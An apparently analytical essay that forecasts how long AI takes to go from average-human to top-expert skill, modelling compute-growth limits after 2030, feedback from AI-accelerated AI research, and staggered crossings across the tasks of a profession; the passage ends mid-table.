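With compute growth alone, Greenblatt's width of 4 to 5 OOMs for a profession of 2 million people takes six to eight years to cross. He estimated for Redwood Research that AI progress has recently been worth about 15x effective compute a year, or 1.2 OOMs. Compute grows 4.5x to 5x a year, so algorithms contribute about 3x. At 1.2 OOMs a year, crossing a width of 4.2 OOMs takes 3.5 years, and crossing 5 OOMs takes 4.2 years. The narrower range inside an AI company, from the median employee to the best few, takes a little over two years.

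The table gives crossing times for other widths, with training compute growing 4.5x a year:

| Algorithmic progress a year | OOMs a year | Years for 1 OOM | Years for 2 OOMs | Years for 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 1.6x | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 3x | 0.48 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 6x | 0.78 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10x | 1.00 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A rate of 3x is a cautious default that matches the historical record for pretraining and is close to what Greenblatt's figure implies. Rates of 6x or 10x are more plausible for skills such as programming and mathematics, where developers have put a lot of work into new training data and reinforcement learning. The catch-up rates of 16x to 60x shouldn't be used for a first crossing.

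Algorithmic progress is less smooth than the formula assumes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the gain from the transformer at about 7x, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An advance of that size during a crossing acts like a jump in investment and reduces the width by 0.85 OOMs. A crossing with no such advance takes longer than it would at the average rate.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more than the crossing times they imply, because growth in training compute also shortens the crossing in every case. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.6x to 10x a year cuts the time for the standard example by only about half, from 2.3 years to 1.2.

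## Adjusting for slower compute growth after 2030

The crossing times so far are based on the assumption that training compute grows at a constant rate. That is reasonable for a crossing that ends within a few years, but growth of 4x to 5x a year probably can't last far into the 2030s. Once growth slows, the rest of any unfinished crossing will take longer.

### Limits on compute growth

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow in 2030:

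| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as signals pass through the chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that electricity would probably run short first, followed by chips. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. If the largest run grew 4.5x a year from there, it would pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2029 and reach 2 × 10³⁰, the top of the paper's range for electricity, by January 2031.

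A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts (GW). That is 200 times the power Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model, for 5,000 times the compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs to make up the difference. Developers can't keep lowering precision or lengthening runs forever, and chips have become only about 1.28x more efficient a year. If compute kept growing 4x a year after 2030 and only chip efficiency kept improving, at that same rate, the power for the largest run would grow 3.1x a year. It would reach 59 GW in 2032 and about 570 GW in 2034, more than the 477 GW that the United States produced on average in 2023.

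Chip supply poses a similar problem. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated in 2025 that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity, which was growing 2.3x a year. If the largest run grows 4.5x a year, its share roughly doubles annually, reaching 10% after two years and 40% after four. Epoch's earlier analysis assumed that one company could obtain 10% to 40% of the supply. On these figures, the largest run would reach that limit between late 2027 and late 2029. It could then grow only as fast as total capacity, and 2 OOMs would take 5.5 years.

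To avoid that slowdown, the industry would have to build capacity much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have taken most of the available chips, this spending would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing at 4x a year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would take it to $8 trillion in 2030.

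Large technology companies are already spending nearly all the cash they earn. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year while cash from their operations grew 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would then have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Investors still seem confident. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's forecast for the year's AI spending rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

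Supply is also tight. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from 6x in 2023. Memory chips are one bottleneck. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) cites the investment bank Jefferies, which says limited supply has given the three remaining makers of DRAM, the standard type of memory, unprecedented power over prices. High prices also give them a reason to expand, so the memory shortage is better evidence of slower growth in the next few years than of a lasting limit.

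Longer runs will probably stop contributing to growth before any of this. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their practical limit of about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. The limit comes from a trade-off. A developer who must finish by a fixed date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of L years does useful work proportional to

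L × e^(−r × L)

The best length for a training run is 1/r, where r is the combined growth rate of chips and algorithms. With chips improving 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, r is ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, which gives 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* gives 3.55 years when only hardware improves, so slower algorithmic progress would make longer runs worthwhile again. If runs stop lengthening and nothing makes up for it, growth in training compute falls from 4.5x to about 3.2x a year, and the standard example takes 3.9 years instead of 3.1.

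Large projects also take longer to build. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. Investors who want to see a return before paying for the next increase therefore wait longer each time. On the existing trend, OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this until about 2035, which implies its value would grow by roughly 1.5x a year instead of 2.2x. Because chips also improve, computing power would grow by about 2x a year.

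### A growth rate that changes partway

Suppose training compute grows 4.5x a year until January 2031 and 1.6x a year after that. The 1.6x is only illustrative, but it is close to what would happen if spending on AI chips stopped growing. The total computing power of the world's AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If companies kept spending the same amount each year after such a tripling, chips improved 1.35x a year, and none wore out, the total would grow 1.9x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in each of the next two. That averages 1.6x a year, and the largest training run would grow at the same pace if its length and its share of the chips stayed constant.

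The two rates are 0.65 and 0.20 OOMs a year. If a crossing begins s years before the slowdown and hasn't finished when growth slows, it takes

T = s + (W − 0.65 × s) / 0.20

In the standard example, a crossing that begins in January 2028 covers 1.95 of its 2 OOMs before growth slows, and the remaining 0.05 takes three months, for a total of about 3.3 years. One that begins in January 2030 covers only 0.65 OOMs before growth slows and takes about 7.8 years in total. One that begins in January 2031 takes ten years.

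One year of fast growth covers as much of the crossing as 3.25 years of slow growth, so each year's delay in starting adds 2.25 years to the crossing. Each year earlier that the slowdown comes has the same effect. If the slowdown came in January 2029, the crossing that began in January 2028 would take 7.8 years. The date of the slowdown therefore matters about as much as the width for any crossing under way around 2030.

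Deliberate pauses would also slow growth. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 for safety reasons. The calculation sets growth to zero during a pause. If every leading developer paused for a year, a crossing that still finished before growth slowed would take a year longer. The delay is larger if the pause comes before January 2031 and pushes part of the crossing past that date, because that part then happens at the slower growth rate. With a year's pause in 2029, the crossing that began in January 2028 would take about 6.5 years instead of 3.3. The delay would be shorter if developers kept building data centres during the pause, because the first training run afterwards could return to the earlier trend immediately. If only one developer paused, a competitor might finish the crossing on time.

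### Whether algorithms slow down too

Continued algorithmic progress would shorten the ten-year crossing. If it holds at 3x a year (0.48 OOMs), a crossing that begins in January 2031 takes 2 / (0.20 + 0.48) = 2.9 years. If it slows in proportion to compute growth, it adds only 0.15 OOMs a year, and the crossing takes 2 / (0.20 + 0.15) = 5.7 years.

The argument for a proportional slowdown is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, express it with a standard economic model of research:

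dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

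This version assumes that researchers are never the bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues also give a version that includes researchers, using an estimate for OpenAI that weights staff at about two thirds and compute at one third. If staff keep growing by 1.6x a year, as OpenAI's have, the slowdown in the standard example cuts algorithmic progress by about 40% instead of 70%, and the crossing takes 4.2 years. But companies pay for staff and chips out of the same investment, so hiring might slow too.

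There is little direct evidence for choosing between these versions. Compute and algorithms have improved together for more than a decade, so we can't tell from the historical record how algorithmic progress would change if compute growth slowed. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past algorithmic gain came from designs whose advantage grows with scale, which gives some support to the pessimistic side. If compute grew more slowly, developers would get such gains more slowly even if researchers had as many ideas as before. Epoch AI also thinks algorithmic innovations depend partly on growing compute, but calls this "a key uncertainty".

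*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) expects developers to respond to compute limits by investing more in algorithms, which would partly offset the slowdown. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) goes further, arguing there is a good chance that software could keep accelerating without more hardware, though it considers a world where AI does the research.

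The answer also depends on what causes the slowdown. A shortage of money or electricity limits both experiments and the final training run, while a limit on run length affects only the final run. Progress also wouldn't slow at once. In the model, the pace of algorithmic progress takes time to adjust to a new rate of compute growth, and it takes longer when compute grows slowly. So 5.7 years looks too long for a crossing that begins just as growth slows, and around four years is a better central guess.

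The table gives the results for other starting dates:

| Crossing of 2 OOMs begins in January | Years with compute alone | Years if algorithms hold at 3x | Years if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2029 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2030 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 2031 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

If algorithmic progress is counted as well as compute, the slowdown matters for a skill with this wide a gap between average human and top expert only if AI reaches the average human level after early 2029, because AI that gets there sooner reaches the top expert level before compute growth slows.

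### Forecasts that include a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to the time horizon, which the AI evaluation organisation METR defines as how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They assume that it rises as a fixed power of effective compute, and they checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of different sizes that share training methods. Ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The same power fitted both families well, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

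They then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. On these projections, an AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period, as with late crossings in the standard example. If the levelling off is real, the delays are even longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. The dates depend on a trend that ends in 2025, and faster progress since then would bring them forward.

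Other forecasters expect the slowdown to begin at about the same time. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", since developers still have new compute arriving and some gains to come from the last round of scaling. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so matching the progress of the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. The standard example assumes a similar slowdown, to 1.6x a year, or 0.20 OOMs, which is a little under a third of the earlier 0.65.

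Those 20 to 25 years assume that algorithmic progress doesn't make up for slower compute growth. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that even if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy, algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware improving 1.4x a year still add an OOM of effective compute every 1.6 years. Two OOMs would then take 3.2 years, hardly longer than the standard example takes today on compute alone. But if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, the same 2 OOMs would take almost eight years. Both sides expect compute growth to slow, and they disagree mostly about algorithms.

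### The case that growth continues

Epoch AI saw no single compelling reason for current trends to break before 2030. It projected that the largest models in 2030 would use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. Its earlier analysis found that electricity needn't be a hard limit, because the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and companies could add large amounts of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to.

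Revenue is the best argument for continued spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in its compute spending at 4x a year. Companies can also build data centres faster than usual. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days.

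Construction plans suggest slower growth. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. In Epoch AI's list of sites, the largest in May 2026 had the computing power of 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the largest planned for January 2028 would have that of 3.7 million, which is growth of 2.7x a year. The planned sites don't support growth of 4.5x a year on their own, but developers may still announce larger ones, and they can spread one training run over several.

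Growth at close to the present rate until about 2030 is therefore plausible, though not assured. Growth of 4x a year well into the 2030s is much harder to defend, because Epoch AI thinks it would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Even without that speedup, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add to their stock of chips for years and could keep training new models on it.

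### Skills still uncrossed in 2030

The wider the range between the average human and the top expert in a skill, the earlier AI must reach average level to match the top expert before January 2031. If compute grows 4.5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, AI must reach average level by about March 2029 for a 2 OOM range and by mid-2027 for a 4 OOM range. For 5 OOMs, the upper estimate for a profession of 2 million people, the deadline was August 2026. If AI was still below the median practitioner in a professional skill that wide at that date, it probably won't match the top expert before growth slows.

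Programming and mathematics are unlikely to belong to this group. A computer can often check the answers in these fields, and Ord points out that reinforcement learning works best where such checks exist. Neither field has to wait for physical experiments. Developers have much less to train on for skills such as managing people or judging a long research project.

Epoch AI listed several weaknesses of AI in 2025 that might persist to 2030, including poor reliability, trouble using long documents to solve hard problems, and difficulty taking consequential actions in the real world. It couldn't say which of them more compute would fix, but it expected physical parts of science to advance less than digital ones. Manual trades probably face the same difficulty, since robots have to practise in the world or in a simulation good enough to replace it. For a skill 4 OOMs wide that receives a frontier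 budget, an AI that first matches an average electrician in January 2031 would take another 5.9 years to match the best one if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, or 11.4 years if their improvement slows along with compute growth.

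## Adjusting for AI that speeds up AI research

AI research differs from fields like Go and law because skill at it produces algorithmic progress. An AI that gets better at Go doesn't help anyone train the next Go program, and one that gets better at law might earn its developer some money but doesn't design training methods. By the time an AI is halfway from the average AI researcher to the best, it may already be helping developers cover the other half faster. Assuming a constant growth rate ignores this and so overestimates the crossing time.

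If AI finds better algorithms, the next general-purpose model will probably improve at other skills too, such as law. A crossing from average human to top expert in law during those years will then take less time. How much less depends on how good AI has become at research, regardless of its progress in law.

### A growth rate that rises with ability

The standard example takes 1.8 years when compute grows 0.65 OOMs a year and algorithms add a steady 0.48. Suppose now that the skill is AI research. At the bottom of the range AI adds nothing to the pace of algorithmic progress, and at the top it makes that progress F times as fast. If the speed-up rises evenly in between, and x is the number of OOMs covered so far,

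dx/dt = g + a × (1 + (F − 1) × x / W)

The compute term g stays at 0.65, because better algorithms don't manufacture chips. With F = 5 and W = 2, effective compute grows by 1.13 OOMs a year at the bottom and 3.05 at the top. Adding up the time spent on each small step gives

T = W / (a × (F − 1)) × ln((g + a × F) / (g + a))

T = (1 / 0.96) × ln(3.05 / 1.13) ≈ 1.0 years

The first OOM takes nearly eight months and the second takes less than five. The crossing time T is still proportional to the width W, so a factor of 5 shortens a crossing of any width by about 42%. The table also includes 2.5 OOMs, the lower estimate for going from the median employee at an AI company to the best few.

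| Speed-up at the top (F) | Years for 2 OOMs | Years for 2.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Raising the maximum speed-up from fivefold to tenfold shortens the crossing by only about four months, because AI still has to get through the bottom of the range, where it helps researchers very little. For the same reason, it matters how early the speed-up arrives. The crossing takes eight months if AI gives the full fivefold speed-up from the start, but 1.2 years if it gives none until it is halfway through the range and the full speed-up after that.

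AI's speed-up of AI research matters more when compute grows slowly. A crossing that begins in January 2031, after compute growth has fallen to 0.20 OOMs a year, takes 2.9 years if algorithms keep improving at 3x a year. It takes 1.4 years if AI speeds up that improvement by a factor that rises to 5. The 1.4-year estimate is probably too short, since slower compute growth would also leave researchers with less compute for experiments.

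### Models of the feedback

Tom Davidson's full takeoff model covers more than algorithms. Its inputs include the compute needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive work, the width of the gap, how fast people raise spending, and how quickly research gets harder. At each time step, the model calculates how many tasks AI can do and adds the AI's labour to research on software and chips. In the model, AI also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

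For a gap of 4 OOMs, Davidson gets about 12 years if AI doesn't help with the research and 5 years if it does. The simple calculation that gave eight years left out some bottlenecks. When he varied the inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

For research tasks alone, the median was longer, at 4.3 years, even though research is the skill that drives the feedback. Davidson thinks AI may automate research well before most other work. In that case, the research crossing would begin with little help from AI, and AI would already be doing most of the research by the time the crossing for the whole economy began.

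The AI Futures Project's takeoff model, the source of two of the earlier milestones for the human range, puts more weight on how good the AI is at research. It treats research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, separately from coding. Taste rises by some number of standard deviations for each unit of effective compute, and better taste produces more progress per experiment. That progress raises effective compute, which improves taste again.

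Suppose the best few researchers at a company get four times as much out of an experiment as the median researcher, who is 3 SDs below them. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, each OOM makes the AI's experiments about 1.7 times as productive, and 2 OOMs make them three times as productive. With F = 3, the crossing takes 1.3 years. It may take longer, because a company's best people already choose its most important experiments, so an AI with average taste improves only the decisions that weaker researchers would have made.

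There is some evidence that AI is getting better at these decisions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of its models with human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better research decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in November 2026. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter author thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the project's own figure.

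Ryan Greenblatt's article for Redwood Research starts at the top of the range, when AI has fully automated research at a company. He imagines 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and working 50 times as fast, which is equivalent to a million people. His median guess is that they would achieve 6 OOMs of software progress in their first year, about 12 times the historical 0.48 a year. With F = 12, the standard example takes about eight months. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), only a few thousand people now develop the most advanced models, so Greenblatt's million would multiply the workforce by hundreds, and a 12-fold speedup is a modest return on that much labour.

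Forethought, where Davidson now works, thinks there is a good chance that software progress could keep accelerating even if the number of chips stayed fixed. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson said that only "double digits" of top human researchers might be behind today's biggest innovations. AI could provide thousands or millions of researchers at that level, and more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run even more.

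This can be put into the research equation from the last section, where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and its effort rises in step with algorithmic efficiency A, then

(growth rate of A) ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With λ at 0.6, for example, a β of 0.4 makes each doubling of efficiency take 13% less time than the last, while a β of 1.2 makes each take about 50% longer. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 as their working value for the ratio, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently grown about 3x a year. That value is the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, so a small error in either growth rate would change the answer.

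### Limits on the speed-up

AI can add research labour but not chips, and most research compute already goes to experiments. Suppose research effort depends on labour and compute in proportion to what a developer spends on each. If AI makes labour 12 times as productive and compute stays the same, effort rises 5.2-fold when labour is two thirds of the spending, but only 2.3-fold when it is one third. The higher share matches the OpenAI estimate that Whitfill and colleagues used, and the lower one is close to Cottier and colleagues' estimate of salaries as a share of model development costs.

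The speed-up is smaller still if labour can't easily replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say the one attempt to measure this at AI companies was inconclusive. Using AI to do research also takes chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the work valuable, but chips used for it can't be used for experiments.

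Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they pay off, as Gundlach and colleagues found for most past gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the effect of algorithms, A, can never exceed training compute, T:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once algorithms have caught up with compute, capability rises only as fast as T², or 1.3 OOMs a year if compute grows by 0.65 OOMs a year. The standard example would then take 1.5 years however fast the AI researchers worked. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found this kind of algorithm because compute was growing quickly and they had little reason to look for any other. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for other kinds.

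Ideas also get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that suggests the same is true of AI. They find that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of it has taken more resources than the last. So the steady 0.48 OOMs a year in the illustrative model comes from fast-growing staff and computing budgets.

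Some kinds of improvement have a limit. If the low-level code for a training run uses 50% of what the chips can do, AI can at most double that, a gain of 0.3 OOMs. Or suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that fade unless AI starts to improve whatever is holding progress back.

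People still do some of the work as well. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing much more code, human review became the constraint, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slow part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

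If AI makes 80% of research 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research overall goes 3.75 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only 5 times as fast. For F to go much above 5, people would have to do less than a fifth of the work.

One argument for optimism is that the human role in AI research could shrink suddenly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. In his view, both fields reward persistently picking up many easy gains. That describes tuning and debugging better than deciding what kind of model to build next.

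### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI progress could keep accelerating if human staff and compute stopped growing. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on the single capability score that Ho and colleagues developed. A model gains about 6.5 ECI points each time its compute grows by a factor of e, or 15 points per OOM. If each extra point raises research effort by a proportion u, the loop sustains itself when

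(return to research) × u × 6.5 > 1

With a return to research of 1, u has to be at least 0.15, meaning that a model one point better has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. To see how close AI is to that, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that engineers got no speed-up from the first model and a 4x speed-up from the second. The 4x figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, and the paper calls it very likely too high. A 4x speed-up over 16 points works out to 9% per point, so the loop is at most 56% as strong as it needs to be.

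A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress a good deal faster. If each OOM of progress from people and chips leads to another 0.56 OOMs through AI, and those lead to 0.31 more, the total approaches

1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 OOMs

Progress would eventually run 2.3 times as fast as without AI, provided staff and compute kept growing. But the 4x applies to labour, which is only part of research. If labour is a third of research, the same survey gives a loop strength of 0.19, and progress would run only 1.2 times as fast.

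Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reaches a similarly low figure. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same kind of product, the loop's strength is 0.1 to 0.2, enough to make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. He bases his case partly on OpenAI data, which he reads as showing that AI can still automate only short stretches of research. He also saw no acceleration in AI progress as of September 2026.

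Both estimates describe the loop's past behavior. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon sustain itself. But rapid progress alone doesn't prove that it already does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that more productive research can speed up progress without making the loop self-amplifying, and that rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplification. It also finds that a whole industry can become self-amplifying through shared improvements even if no single company is.

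### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic reported that its AI systems led 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from 1% in March, with people giving only general direction. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also assists with the other 74%, or smaller if people now spend more time checking its work.

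The company's own estimate of the speed-up was higher. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report was less certain. METR calculated from one of its main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, barely below the factor of 2 in the public report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

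METR did this review as part of a larger assessment, for which it spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, including results from unreleased models. In November it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that growth in training compute hadn't sped up, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

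This is faster than most people expected. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. The upper end of METR's range is already at that tripled rate. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

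The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. With models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4x, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Naam had only public models to go on, which may be why he saw no acceleration. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, part of the doubling is a return to normal.

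Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual output isn't the same as company output. But limits on compute and human review would produce a large gap between individual and company speed-ups. With labour at a third of research spending, making workers 12 times as productive makes research 2.3 times as fast.

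### The size of the correction today

METR's estimate is easy to use here because ECI points rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Doubling the yearly gain in points therefore doubles the growth of effective compute, from 1.13 to 2.26 OOMs a year in the standard example. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution alone raises growth to 2.03 OOMs a year. The table applies the same 80% to METR's other figures and holds the speed-up constant during the crossing.

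| Overall speed-up | Where it comes from | Multiple of normal algorithmic progress due to AI | Years for 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | No feedback | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.3x | Low end of METR's range | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.4x | Models from all developers | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2x | METR's central estimate for Anthropic | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 3x | High end of METR's range | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The evidence supports multiplying algorithmic progress by 1.5 to 3 for a crossing under way now. This shortens the standard example from 1.8 years to between 1.0 and 1.5 years. The lower half of the 1.5 to 3 range seems safer for the field as a whole, because the higher figures come from one company and mostly unpublished data. A multiple that climbs to 5 or 10 is reasonable as a scenario for AI research, but nobody has measured one yet. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it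 had little confidence in that finding.

A forecaster should apply this correction only to a rate of algorithmic progress measured before late 2025, because later rates already include some of AI's help. Estimates of a range's width based on how quickly AI recently crossed it need the opposite adjustment. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that goes from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers in one year, while progress runs at three times its earlier rate. That range equals three years of progress at the earlier rate, so recording it as one year would make it look far too narrow.

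The correction also fits some skills better than others. METR measured well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to appear first where answers are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics. Faster research may do much less for an AI learning to manage people, because better algorithms don't give it the practice it lacks. For a skill like that, 1.8 years is still the better estimate for crossing 2 OOMs.

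## Extending the calculation from one task to a broad skill

A lawyer searches case law, drafts contracts, questions witnesses and talks clients into settling. An AI might beat every human at searching case law years before it can question a witness as well as an average lawyer. For law as a whole, the crossing starts when AI enters the human range at the first of these tasks and ends when it exceeds that range at the last one. That can take several times as long as crossing the range at any single task.

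### Adding up staggered crossings

Let bᵢ be the training compute, in OOMs, that an AI needs to match the average human at task i, and let wᵢ be the width of that task. AI leaves the human range at task i when compute reaches bᵢ + wᵢ, so

total span = max(bᵢ + wᵢ) − min(bᵢ)

If every task has the same width w, the last task to start is also the last to finish, and the total span is the spread of the starting points plus the width of that last task:

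total span = (max bᵢ − min bᵢ) + w

Suppose a profession has five tasks, each with a range of 2 OOMs, as in the standard example. The bottom of the range is 10²⁴ FLOP for the easiest task and ten times higher for each successive task. The starting points therefore spread over 4 OOMs, and the hardest task's own range adds 2 more, for a total span of 6 OOMs.

| Task | FLOP at the bottom | FLOP at the top | Years in the human range, compute alone | Years in the human range, with 3x algorithmic progress |
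|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 0 to 3.1 | 0 to 1.8 |
| B | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 1.5 to 4.6 | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| C | 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 3.1 to 6.1 | 1.8 to 3.5 |
| D | 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ | 4.6 to 7.7 | 2.7 to 4.4 |
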